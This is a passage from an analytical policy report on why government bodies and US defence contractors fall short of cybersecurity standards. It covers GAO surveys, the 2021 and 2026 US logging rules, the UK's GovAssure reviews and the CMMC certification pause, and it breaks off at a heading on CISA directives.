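Accountability was a factor at 21 of the 24 agencies, resources at 19, workforce problems at 14, unclear roles at 12 and federated systems at nine. One inspector described a lack of accountability for security duties and too little oversight to make sure that staff carried them out consistently. Others pointed to high turnover among leaders. Inspectors who cited resources usually complained that the IT budget was too small to buy all the tools that policy required. In federated agencies, divisions largely run their own systems, and some inspectors said that divisions did not always tell headquarters about them.

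The totals overstate the importance of accountability as a cause. Only seven inspectors called it significant, and for every cause most answers were "somewhat" or "not a factor". Answers about federated systems were more divided. Thirteen inspectors dismissed the problem, but four of the nine who reported it called it significant, as one would expect if the problem depends on how an agency is organised.

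Inspectors' answers are valuable because they have less reason than agencies to blame a lack of money. But inspectors are also auditors, whose job is to look for gaps in responsibility. GAO chose the five causes in the survey and did not include legacy IT, the obstacle that Australian bodies mention most, so the survey cannot show whether accountability matters more than old technology.

GAO also reviewed the inspectors' audit reports for fiscal 2022. The most common causes in those reports were unclear, outdated or missing agency policies and the lack of a working process for making sure that staff met requirements. Deliberate decisions by managers not to fix a weakness, and shortages of staff or money, were less common. Lacking a process to check compliance can itself be a failure of accountability, so the two sets of results are fairly similar.

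GAO also asked officials at five agencies with relatively high scores what had helped. All five mentioned good internal communication. The Department of Justice holds weekly meetings with its divisions about weaknesses they have not yet fixed, and monitors their systems on a live dashboard. Its rating rose from ineffective to effective in 2022. But two of the five agencies, Energy and the Small Business Administration, were rated ineffective in both 2021 and 2022, so this is weak evidence that communication raised agencies' ratings.

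Based on the survey, GAO recommended that OMB design measures aimed at the causes the inspectors had named, such as weak accountability. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed. In January 2025 it told GAO that it was taking action but gave no details, and the recommendation was still open that February (GAO).

### The logging rule of 2021

An overall rating combines so many factors that it is hard to see why an agency failed. The event-logging rule is easier to study because it had one subject, one deadline and a known result.

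An event log is a record of what happens on a computer system, such as who logged in, from where, and which files they opened. Investigators need logs after a break-in to find out how the attackers got in, which machines they reached and what they took. Without logs, an agency may never know whether the attackers have left.

After the SolarWinds breach, the government concluded that its logs were inadequate. Starting in September 2019, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the networks of SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. It planted malicious code in the software, which federal agencies and other customers then downloaded. In May 2021 President Biden ordered improvements in how agencies prevent, detect and investigate attacks, and in August OMB issued a memorandum on logging.

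The memorandum defined four tiers, from zero ("not effective") to three ("advanced"), and gave agencies two years to reach tier three. It listed the types of log agencies had to collect and required them to keep the data for 30 months, according to Splunk, which sells software for storing and searching logs.

At the August 2023 deadline, three of the 23 civilian agencies were at tier three, none were at tier two, three were at tier one and 17 were at tier zero, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023).

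An agency at tier zero could still have logs. In fiscal 2022, 14 of the 23 agencies reported logging security events on all of their critical software. No more than six agencies were above tier zero in August 2023, so at least eight of those 14 were at tier zero because they had not met the rest of the basic requirements. Like Australia's overall score, an agency's tier is a poor guide to how far it fell short.

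Agencies told GAO that staff shortages, technical problems with logging, and limits on sharing threat information had held them back. Cost was also a problem, because the volume of data became expensive to store and agencies needed new tools to analyze it (Federal News Network). GAO made 20 recommendations to 19 agencies, chiefly to finish implementing the logging requirements. Sixteen agencies agreed, and none disagreed.

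The same presidential order got a much better result when it told agencies to install software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. It told them to work towards covering 80 per cent of their machines, and by August 2023, 16 of the 23 had reported reaching that figure. CISA had used money from a pandemic relief law to buy 1.2 million licences for agencies that needed them, and helped to install the software (OMB). Putting one product on many machines is simpler than collecting, storing and searching logs from every system, so money and help may not explain the whole difference. But the agencies, their managers and the president's order were the same in both cases, so general indifference to security is an unconvincing explanation for the logging failure.

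### The replacement of 2026

On 22 May 2026, OMB's director withdrew the logging rule with immediate effect. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) wrote that the old policy had improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that some of its requirements had "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". His example was storing vast amounts of data with no clear use.

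The new rule is meant to help agencies spot suspicious activity as it happens and reconstruct attacks afterwards. It lists eleven things that agencies must be able to do with their logs, rather than a long list of log types. These include identifying who carried out an operation and working out how much data an attacker affected. The rule rates agencies on a new scale from zero to four, and they must reach Level 3. As in Australia, an agency's weakest element determines its level.

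Vought gave CISA 90 days to write the technical guidance, and the countdown for agencies began with its publication. CISA published it on 20 August 2026, the last day allowed, according to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. That puts the deadlines on these dates:

| Deadline | Required step | Equipment in a central inventory | Inventoried equipment with the required logs | How long agencies must keep logs |
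|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2026 | Submit a logging plan | – | – | – |
| 18 December 2026 | Level 1 | 70% | 50% | 6 months |
| 16 February 2027 | Level 2 | 80% | 80% | 12 months |
| 6 July 2027 | Level 3 | 90% | 90% | 12 months, the first 3 ready to search |

The rule is inconsistent about how long logs must stay immediately searchable. Its minimum baseline requires six months, but Level 3 requires only three. The six-month requirement starts at Level 4, which has no deadline. An agency could therefore reach the highest compulsory level on time and still fall short of the stated minimum.

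### A bad rule corrected, or a standard lowered

Supporters of the change can point to the results of August 2023. When 20 of 23 organisations miss a deadline, and 17 of them are still at the lowest tier after two years, it is reasonable to suspect a problem with the rule itself. Storage costs money that an agency could spend on people to read the logs, and two-year-old logs are of little use if nobody reads the current ones. John Harmon of Elastic, another company that sells logging software, told CyberScoop (*White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*) that the new memo "sharpens focus on real-time threat detection" and lets agencies design logging around their missions. The new rule is also stricter in some respects. Splunk notes that it extends to industrial control equipment and internet-connected devices, and agencies have less than a year from the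 guidance to reach Level 3, whereas the old rule gave them two years to reach the top tier.

Critics can reply that three agencies did meet the old rule, so compliance was possible for some. Vought gave no cost figures and did not say which requirements agencies found unworkable, or how many agencies did. He also warned that attackers can keep their access undetected for "a substantial period of time", which is a reason to keep logs longer, but the required period fell from 30 months to 12. He objected to "some requirements" but withdrew all of them at once.

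Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected mainly to this timing. Leiserson, who had worked on cybersecurity in the Biden White House, told CyberScoop that agencies would have no new guidance for at least 90 days and a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. He asked why OMB had not issued the guidance and the new rule together. Under the dates set later, almost seven months separate the withdrawal of the old tiers from the first compulsory level of the new scale. OMB could have avoided that gap by keeping the old rule in force until December, perhaps without the 30-month requirement.

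There is a fairly strong case against requiring 30 months of storage, but only a weak one for scrapping all the other requirements on the same day. The withdrawal changed the compliance record without changing any agency's security. An agency still at tier zero was almost three years late on 21 May 2026 and had no logging level to meet the next day. Australia's stricter 2023 standard had the reverse effect, lowering ratings for systems that had not changed.

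The new deadlines will be a better test of whether the old rule was the problem. If it was, most agencies should be at Level 3 by July 2027. If most are not, the cause is probably staffing, money and management. The memo does little to change these, since it offers technical advice and training but no new funding, and sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Agencies will report their own progress, as percentages of systems at each level, so establishing how many have met the standard will again require an outside check like GAO's in 2023.

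## The United Kingdom: what independent checks found after years of self-assessment

The British government relied on its departments' own reports for five years before it arranged an outside check. In 2018 the Government Security Group, the part of the Cabinet Office that sets security rules for the rest of government, introduced minimum cybersecurity measures. Each year departments graded themselves against these measures in a "security health check", and nobody validated their answers. According to *Government cyber resilience* (2025), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, the group estimated from these returns that 25 per cent of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022.

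Even in these self-assessments, three-quarters of organisations seemed to fall short. So the government knew before any independent check that the implementation gap was large, but it didn't know which systems were weak, in what way, or how reliable the answers were.

The Cabinet Office set ambitious targets anyway in its January 2022 strategy. It aimed for the government's critical functions to be "significantly hardened to cyber attack" by 2025, and for every public sector organisation, including local councils, to be resilient to known weaknesses and attack methods by 2030. "Significantly hardened" is hard to measure, and the Government Security Group did not agree even interim measures of progress until March 2023.

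### How GovAssure works

In April 2023 the group launched GovAssure, an annual scheme that assesses individual IT systems against the Cyber Assessment Framework from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The framework describes outcomes an organisation should achieve rather than specific products or settings.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
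| 1. Context | The department describes its essential services, the threats it faces and how much risk it will accept |
| 2. Scope | The department identifies the critical IT systems behind those services and chooses which to assess; it agrees a target profile for them with the Government Security Group, either "baseline" or "enhanced" |
| 3. Self-assessment | The department grades each chosen system against the profile and collects evidence |
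| 4. Independent review | An outside assessor checks the grades and the evidence |
| 5. Final assessment | The assessor reports and recommends improvements; the department and the group agree a targeted improvement plan |

Departments still grade themselves, but they now have to produce evidence, which someone else reviews. The target also varies with the risk, so a department that foreign states are likely to attack can face a harder test than one they will probably ignore. This gives departments some say in their standard, although the group has to agree to it.

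The group launched GovAssure three months late, with less support than planned and some of the guidance unfinished, because it was busy with a security flaw that affected the whole of government. The first year then overran by four months because some departments were dealing with cyber incidents and staff shortages. The group has since tightened its rules so that, from 2026–27, only companies in an NCSC audit scheme can carry out the independent reviews, according to UK Government Security's *govassure newsletters*.

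### What the reviewers found

Thirty-five government organisations took part in the first year, which ended in July 2024. They assessed 72 systems, and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. The reviewers found low maturity across departments in several basic controls, including asset management (knowing what equipment, software and data the organisation has), protective monitoring (watching systems for signs of attack) and response planning (deciding in advance how to handle an attack).

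Departments had largely overestimated their own resilience, especially those with the weakest security. Honest error is a plausible explanation, as it was in Australia, because a department without a full inventory of its systems cannot know what it has failed to protect.

The 72 systems were not a random sample. Most organisations assessed one to three systems, and the Government Security Group has never tried to count how many critical systems the government has. A department could have chosen systems it was proud of, or ones it hoped to get money for. But departments themselves considered all 72 critical to essential services, so neglect of minor systems doesn't explain the missing basics.

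The National Audit Office concluded that the government's resilience was lower than the government had previously estimated. This doesn't show that the true figure for 2022 was below 25 per cent, because GovAssure uses a different standard and the auditors gave no pass rate for it. There is stronger evidence that departments overrated themselves, because they and the reviewers used the same framework.

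Later accounts are similar. In April, Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director of the Government Cyber Unit, which now leads this work, told the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee (2026) that GovAssure's first two years had shown significant gaps and widespread low maturity. He named the same three controls. In September, Breandán Knowlton-Hung, the civil service's deputy chief information security officer, told a conference that scores were improving each year but not fast enough to match the threat (Poireault, 2026, *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit*).

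Outsiders have few ways to check how fast that is. According to UK Government Security's *GovAssure* page, a report on the lessons of the first year is available only to people who write from a government address.

### The systems that GovAssure leaves out

GovAssure does not cover legacy IT. The Government Security Group defined "critical" systems as those that support essential services, but it excluded legacy systems, even if they run essential services, because many of the recommended controls would not apply to such old systems.

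This makes some sense, because a system that cannot run modern controls will predictably fail a review that scores it against them, and the review will reveal little else. But reviewers could have checked for compensating controls, such as cutting the old system off from the rest of the network. The auditors found that the group had no detailed assessment of whether departments had put such controls in place.

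The government has a separate count of legacy systems, from March 2024. It rated a system red if operational or security problems were both likely and serious.

| Legacy systems | Total | With a fully funded repair plan | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated red | 63 | 49 | 14 |
| Not rated red | 165 | 59 | 106 |
| All | 228 | 108 | 120 |

These figures are a minimum, because they come from 27 departments' own reports and the departments may not have found all of their legacy systems. A funded plan also doesn't mean that the system has been fixed. Still, departments had funded plans for 78 per cent of the red-rated systems and only 36 per cent of the others, which suggests that they do respond when someone grades a risk and shows it to them.

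Leaving out legacy IT also makes the results for modern systems harder to interpret, because attackers can break into an old system and move from there to others. In October 2023, a criminal group stole the British Library's data, encrypted its systems and demanded a ransom. The Library concluded that its old network design had given the attackers wider access than a modern one would have. Its older applications had also increased the amount of personal data on the network, and it could not restore some of its old systems afterwards because they would not run on modern servers. It was still rebuilding in January 2025. In June 2026, a parliamentary committee warned that national museums and galleries had not learned from such attacks (Scroxton, 2026, *UK's cultural institutions failing on cyber security, warns PAC*).

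### Why departments fell short

In 2021 the government allocated departments £1.3 billion for cybersecurity and the repair of legacy systems. By January 2023 they had funded the most urgent work. Some then significantly cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities. This was only partly a choice. The Government Security Group told ministers that budget cuts, a lack of skilled staff, trouble with contractors and slow approvals also contributed. The group could not track how much departments were investing in security, which made it hard for it to object.

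In 2023–24 one in three cybersecurity posts in central government was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, who cost at least twice as much as a permanent civil servant. Among security architects, the specialists who design secure systems, 70 per cent of those in post were temporary. Pay was part of the problem. The government also ran training schemes to bring in new people, but its own caps on staff numbers and hiring freezes prevented some departments from using them. The group expected 751 cybersecurity vacancies by 2030 and thought that its own schemes could fill 399 if fully funded, but in January 2025 they were only partly funded.

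The National Audit Office found that departments' senior boards often had no digital leader and no director with cyber expertise, and that leaders did not always see how cyber risk related to their department's goals. Such a board might cut a security programme without fully understanding what it was giving up, although the auditors did not trace any particular cut to this.

The centre of government also had problems. Some departments did not know whether the NCSC or the Government Security Group was responsible for resilience and for managing incidents. One central team offered free security advice but had to contact departments to tell them it existed. By January 2025, three years after the strategy, the Government Security Group had a plan for its own work but no plan setting out what departments should do and by when. It had asked departments in April 2024 to start writing their own plans,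 but had not asked for regular progress reports since.

The auditors attributed much of this to a shortage of staff in the group's cyber directorate, where 32 per cent of posts were vacant at its launch in November 2022. Staffing cannot be the whole explanation, because vacancies had fallen to about 12 per cent by May 2024 and eight months later there was still no plan for the whole of government. The directorate had chosen to prioritise GovAssure and a new centre for coordinating responses to attacks. GovAssure was probably a good choice, since without it the government would still be relying on the health check, but it showed departments their weaknesses without giving them a timetable for fixing them.

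The National Audit Office did not measure how much each cause contributed, and the causes overlap. A department that cannot hire security staff will struggle to spend its security budget, which then looks like spare money to a board under pressure.

### Two missed targets and a new plan

The auditors concluded in January 2025 that the government would miss its target for that year. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, took up the subject in May in *Government cyber resilience* (2025). It found that departments had underestimated the threat, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*.

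In January 2026 the government gave up the 2030 target as well, acknowledging in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) that the aim was "not achievable" by the original date. Admitting this four years early is better than letting the deadline pass in silence, but the plan's implementation chapter sets no new date for making the whole public sector resilient.

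The plan creates the Government Cyber Unit, with more than £210 million of central money, and is meant to settle who is responsible for which risks. The science department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, is responsible for risks too large for any single organisation. Each organisation's accounting officer, usually its permanent secretary or chief executive, is personally accountable for its other risks. Accounting officers must appoint a board member with cyber expertise and a senior official with authority over security. These duties directly address the auditors' findings.

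| Deadline | Selected milestones |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | A mechanism stops departments from diverting money away from critical and legacy systems; every department has a security strategy that fits the plan; 75 per cent of organisations actively manage a register of their cyber risks |
| April 2029 | Every department has a costed plan for itself and the bodies it oversees, and has either secured the money or gained "a clear understanding of funding implications" |
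| After April 2029 | Two-thirds of the systems that GovAssure assesses achieve at least 75 per cent of the outcomes in their profile; every organisation practises its response to an attack each year |

The GovAssure milestone is the closest thing to a replacement for the 2030 target. It can be measured, which was hardly true of "significantly hardened", but it is much lower and belongs to a phase with no end date. The old target covered every public organisation, whereas the new one covers only the systems that GovAssure assesses, and a third of those can miss it. If every system that passed achieved exactly 75 per cent of its outcomes and the rest achieved none, the government would meet the milestone with about half of all outcomes achieved.

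One of the plan's intended outcomes is that the government can see and understand its critical systems, including legacy IT, and manage their risks in time. The department lists this as achieved by the end of the first phase. Oddly, the milestones for that phase require the Government Cyber Unit only to report what proportion of these systems it has assessed, however low, to keep building its capacity to help, and to protect the funding.

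### Doubts about money and powers

The £210 million is for the centre of government, while the minister writes in the foreword that departments "must urgently invest" in replacing legacy systems. The £1.3 billion that departments have already received for security and legacy repairs was not enough. A department can meet the 2029 milestone by identifying a funding shortfall, even if the shortfall remains.

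The government can protect the repair money it has only if it can track it. In May 2026 the science department told the Commons spending committee that its methods for measuring the cost of legacy systems and tracking the funds for repairing them, both due that January, would not be ready until autumn. It blamed limited resources and reorganisation. These details come from *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of the department's response to a report on the use of AI in government. Under the new arrangements, departments will report on ringfenced repair money every six months. That should help, but in October the government also said that its financial systems could not produce annual figures for digital transformation spending, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

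It is also unclear what happens to a department that ignores the plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) names no penalty in the plan's chapter on accountability. A new Technology Risk Group, chaired by DSIT's permanent secretary, will hold accounting officers to account. Many of these officers are permanent secretaries too, so the chair will be disciplining colleagues of the same rank. The group can take difficult cases to the Civil Service Operations Board for further decisions.

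Public embarrassment might have served as a penalty, but the government mostly withholds the names. In February 2026 the department gave the spending committee a list of legacy systems and asked it to keep the list confidential for security reasons, Beyond the Vote reported. In October the government declined to tell the Commons science committee which bodies had yet to adopt basic practices for handling data. As in Australia, secrecy about weak systems is reasonable, but it is less clear that naming a department with poor data practices would help attackers much.

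Parliament has continued to press the government in general terms. The department refused to identify its priority legacy systems within six months, saying it was still establishing how many there were. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the spending committee replied in April that earlier work had already given the department enough information. In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the government for not holding itself to the information security standards that public trust requires. The government has since promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on legacy systems.

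### Help instead of orders

By September 2026, officials were describing a different approach from January's firm central direction. Knowlton-Hung said that a mandate gave the centre permission to direct but not the ability to make change happen. He argued that departments had been unable to act because of their budgets, their systems and other risks, rather than unwilling. The centre would therefore build services that departments want to use, and use its hard authority only for a few risks that could harm everyone (Poireault).

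His account of the past is a little too generous, because some departments chose to spend security money on other things. The British record is also not a good test of mandates, because the National Audit Office found that the Government Security Group had mostly offered guidance rather than setting requirements.

His evidence for the services is better. The government runs a central service that scans thousands of public bodies from the internet and tells them what to fix. Knowlton-Hung said the service had cut the median time to fix weaknesses in internet domains from about 50 days to eight, without ordering anyone to do anything. Nick Woodcraft, who runs the service, explained some of the method in Palmer (2026), *How DSIT Protects Thousands of UK Orgs from Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Staff tell a local council that it could lose its website, rather than explaining the technical fault. People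 resented being sent 15 problems at once, so staff now send them gradually. Some staff work only on helping to get problems fixed.

There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have other causes, but a fall from 50 days to eight is large. The faults are also ones an outsider can see and describe in one message, unlike the gaps in inventories and response plans that GovAssure found.

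## United States defence contractors: self-reported scores and outside certification

Government bodies seldom face a penalty for missing a security standard, but when a company misses one, a customer can end its contract or sue. If agencies fall short because the consequences are weak, companies with security duties in their contracts should do better. Suppliers to the US Defense Department (DoD) provide a test of this. For years the DoD relied on the suppliers' own reports. It then built a system of outside certification, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), but in July 2026 it suspended the most important part, four months before that part was due to start.

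About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which they may not make public. A clause in their contracts gave them until the end of 2017 to implement NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 requirements for protecting such information. The requirements largely overlap with the baselines for agencies, and both include multi-factor authentication and staff training.

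### How companies score themselves

Since 30 November 2020, new contracts have required companies to report their compliance as a single number. Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not implemented, depending on how much harm the gap could do. A company that has implemented nothing scores −203. DIBCAC (2020), the department's assessment centre for contractors, explained to suppliers that partly implementing a requirement earns almost no credit. For example, a company that has trained nine of its ten employees generally loses as many points as one that has trained none.

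The company reports its total score but not which requirements it failed. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires it to give a date by which it expects to reach 110. The department was therefore asking suppliers for these dates three years after the deadline for meeting the requirements.

The department's own methodology gives a self-reported score a confidence level of "Low". Confidence rises to medium if department staff review the company's documents, and to high if they also watch the controls in use.

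### What the inspector general found

Between 2018 and 2023, the department's inspector general carried out five audits of how contractors protected this information, according to JD Supra. The Secretary of Defense had requested one of them, the *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million but could evaluate the contracts of only nine. These figures come from NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019).

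Contractors were not implementing the standard consistently. Common failures included not requiring multi-factor authentication or strong passwords, leaving known weaknesses unfixed, and not controlling removable media such as USB sticks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019). Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies that had signed the contracts had no process for checking compliance.

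In 2022 the DoD Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The rule requiring contractors to report a score did not apply to the contracts reviewed, because they predated it. The Inspector General recommended that the department direct its contracting officers to use their existing authority to assess such companies.

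The 19 contractors in these two reviews are far too few to estimate a failure rate for all 200,000, and the auditors did not choose them to represent the industry. The results can't show whether companies do better or worse than agencies, but they do show that requiring compliance by contract did not ensure it, even four years after the deadline.

The audits also suggest why. A contract creates pressure only if the customer checks what it has bought, and this customer mostly didn't. Without checks, the profit motive can even make security worse, because a supplier that spends less on security can offer a lower price and the buyer can't tell it from a more careful one.

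### MORSECORP: 104 reported, −142 found

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had contracts with the Army and the Air Force. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had billed them while knowing it did not meet their cybersecurity requirements. It also admitted the main facts, which the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* sets out.

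In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104 to the department, six points below the maximum, which meant it claimed to have implemented at least 104 of the 110 requirements. Until that month it had lacked a consolidated written security plan for each of the systems concerned. Under the methodology, companies are supposed to base their self-assessments on such plans.

In July 2022 an outside consultant told MORSECORP that its score was actually −142. The company had not implemented 78 per cent of the required measures, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. That is about 86 of the 110. Some of the 86 may have been partly finished, since the scoring method gives little credit for partial work, but the same method applied when the company gave itself 104.

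MORSECORP had also used another company to host its email from January 2018 to September 2022 without making sure that the host met the required security standard. The controls missing from its own network included some whose absence could lead to "significant exploitation of the network" or the theft of defence information.

The company did not correct its score until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government served it with a subpoena. By then, the department's records had shown a nearly perfect score for MORSECORP for almost two and a half years. The first figure might have been a mistake, but leaving it in place for 11 months after the warning is much harder to excuse. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the company's settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside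 assessment.

### How a false score becomes a debt

The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money. An invoice counts as a claim, and it can be false even if the company delivered the goods, if the company knew it lacked security controls that the contract required. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, and the failure has to matter to the government's decision to pay. Damages can reach three times the government's loss. Liability under the Act requires a claim for government money, unlike liability under the newer laws that penalise AI companies for breaching their published safety frameworks.

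A case against a contractor does not require proof that hackers stole anything. The MORSECORP settlement mentions no breach. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, published by Hive Systems, a security firm that sells compliance services, draws the same lesson from the Georgia Tech Research Corporation's $875,000 settlement.

The Act also helps uncover violations by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000, more than 18 per cent of the total. Employees can see a missing control that no auditor has checked for, and the prospect of a share gives them a good reason to report it.

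Larger companies have settled too. In February 2025, Centene and its subsidiary Health Net, which had administered military health benefits, agreed to pay $11,253,400, according to Alston & Bird. The government alleged that they had not complied with NIST SP 800-53, a larger catalogue of controls. Unlike MORSECORP, they denied the allegations, so the payment is weaker evidence of poor security.

These sums are large for a small company, but few companies have had to pay them. MORSECORP's was only the ninth settlement since the Justice Department began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). A supplier weighing the cost of 110 controls against the chance of having to pay a settlement might well have decided to risk going without them.

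The law may also discourage companies from seeking outside advice. MORSECORP's legal position became much worse once the consultant told it its real score. A company can avoid being told by never hiring a consultant, although deliberate ignorance is no defence under the Act.

### Certification by outsiders

In a law for the 2020 fiscal year, Congress told the department to create a consistent cybersecurity framework for its suppliers. The department responded with CMMC, which checks that companies meet existing security requirements and, for most of them, adds no new ones. After complaints that the first version was too complex and expensive, the department cut it to three levels, which GAO describes as follows.

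| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for public release | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or, if the information is related to defence, an accredited assessment firm; every three years |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that the department considers critical | 134 | DIBCAC, every three years |

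At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A false affirmation could itself lead to a case under the False Claims Act.

The main change was the outside assessments at Level 2. An assessor reads policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected measures, so a written policy alone should not be enough to pass. Assessment firms must pass a DIBCAC assessment before the Cyber AB, a private accreditation body, authorises them. They are less independent than an inspector general because the contractors they assess pay them, but their assessments are still a much stronger check than a self-reported score.

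The department planned four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and mostly let companies assess themselves. Phase II would have made outside certification a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026. Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027. The requirements were to apply to all covered contracts from November 2028, almost 11 years after the original deadline.

Some companies did not wait, and by February 2026 assessors had issued 896 final certificates and 36 conditional ones, with another 110 assessments in progress, according to Cyber AB figures reported by the consultancy Elevate Consult. Each certificate covers a system, not a whole company, so the number of certified companies may be lower. An estimated 118,000 companies will need Level 2, according to a vendor's announcement on Business Wire. Even if the number of certificates had quadrupled by late 2026, it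 would have equalled only about 3 per cent of that total.

The early results are somewhat encouraging. In an industry survey that MeriTalk reported in August 2026, 63 per cent of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. All ten contractors in the inspector general's 2022 review had failed. But the companies in the survey had prepared for the assessment, 97 per cent of them with outside help, and more than a third still did not report passing first time. Companies that expected to fail also had reason to delay being assessed.

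*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' self-reported scores have reached a record high, but that contractors doubt the scores are accurate. Federal agencies' self-reported figures likewise looked better than their inspectors' ratings.

### The contractors' case

Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and they complained most about the cost. The department estimated that a first Level 2 certification would cost a small company about $102,000. About $31,000 of this would go to the assessment firm, and most of the rest would cover the company's own time and paperwork. The Small Business Administration put the total at up to $594,000.

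CSIS explains most of the difference by noting that the department left out the cost of implementing the 110 requirements, because companies were supposed to have met them by 2017. If both estimates are right for the same company, about five-sixths of the $594,000 is for meeting the standard and a sixth is for proving that it has done so, so a complaint about the total is mostly about the cost of a duty the company accepted years ago.

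That does not answer every complaint. Large contractors have demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve controlled information, in case it does later. The department marks such information inconsistently, which makes it hard for a company to know what it has to protect. A new supplier seeking a fixed-price contract may have to pay for security and an assessment before it has won any work, whereas an established one may already have a compliant network.

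The shortage of assessors was a stronger objection, because contractors could do nothing about it. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. If all 118,000 companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each assessment firm would have to complete more than 400 a year. The phased schedule would have spread out the first assessments, and some companies could have assessed themselves, but there were still far too few assessors.

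The shortage was also foreseeable. GAO found that the department had not assessed the risk of having too few assessors or planned for it. Officials said such factors were outside their control and they could waive the certification requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not create assessors and that granting too many could defeat the programme's purpose. In March 2026 the department accepted GAO's recommendation to document these risks and plan for them.

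### The suspension of July 2026

Four months later, on 13 July 2026, the department largely took the contractors' side and suspended Phase II and all later milestones. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, added that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

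The 110 requirements remain in force. The department now enforces them through self-assessments and a limited number of government checks. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 under nearly the same arrangement. The department also told its buyers to remove outside certification from contracts already open for bids, so companies that had paid for a certificate early lost an advantage over competitors that had waited.

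Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, objected that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard (Arrington 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*). The Cyber AB also defended outside certification but accepted that the programme needed less duplicate paperwork. It has an interest in the matter because its role depends on the programme.

The department asked companies for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that over half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because many respondents would otherwise have had to pay. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, relaying an investigation by Federal News Network, reported that internal summaries of 997 responses showed companies often complained about software licences, specialised systems and uncertainty over what they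 had to protect. Some objected to the assessors' fees, but much of the cost came from the security requirements themselves, which the pause left unchanged.

Davies also argued that CMMC relied too much on assessments at a single point in time. The criticism is fair, because a certificate lasts three years and a company's network can change within weeks. But a Level 2 self-assessment is also due only every three years, so the interim arrangement has the same weakness and lacks an outside assessor.

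A task force was supposed to finish its review within 60 days, by mid-September. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force was still setting out short- and medium-term options in late October. The options included clearer marking of sensitive information and a narrower restart of Phase II, but the department had approved neither and had not set a new date for outside certification.

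## Security requirements that agencies did meet

Broad security standards, such as the 110 requirements for defence contractors, have a poor record. US civilian agencies have done better with narrower orders called binding operational directives. Under the 2014 information security law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can issue these compulsory instructions to deal with a known or suspected threat. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, drafts the directives and follows up with the agencies. In 2019 it was tracking 99 of them. The directives do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

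CISA can check compliance with some requirements itself by automatically scanning each agency's internet-facing systems. It uses a commercial tool to look for known flaws and its own tool to check website and email settings. Each agency gets a weekly report listing the flaws, the affected systems and the fixes. But the scans don't cover an agency's internal systems. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) reviewed five directives and found that CISA had verified compliance with two by scanning and had relied on agencies' own reports for the other three.

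### The 2017 order on email and websites

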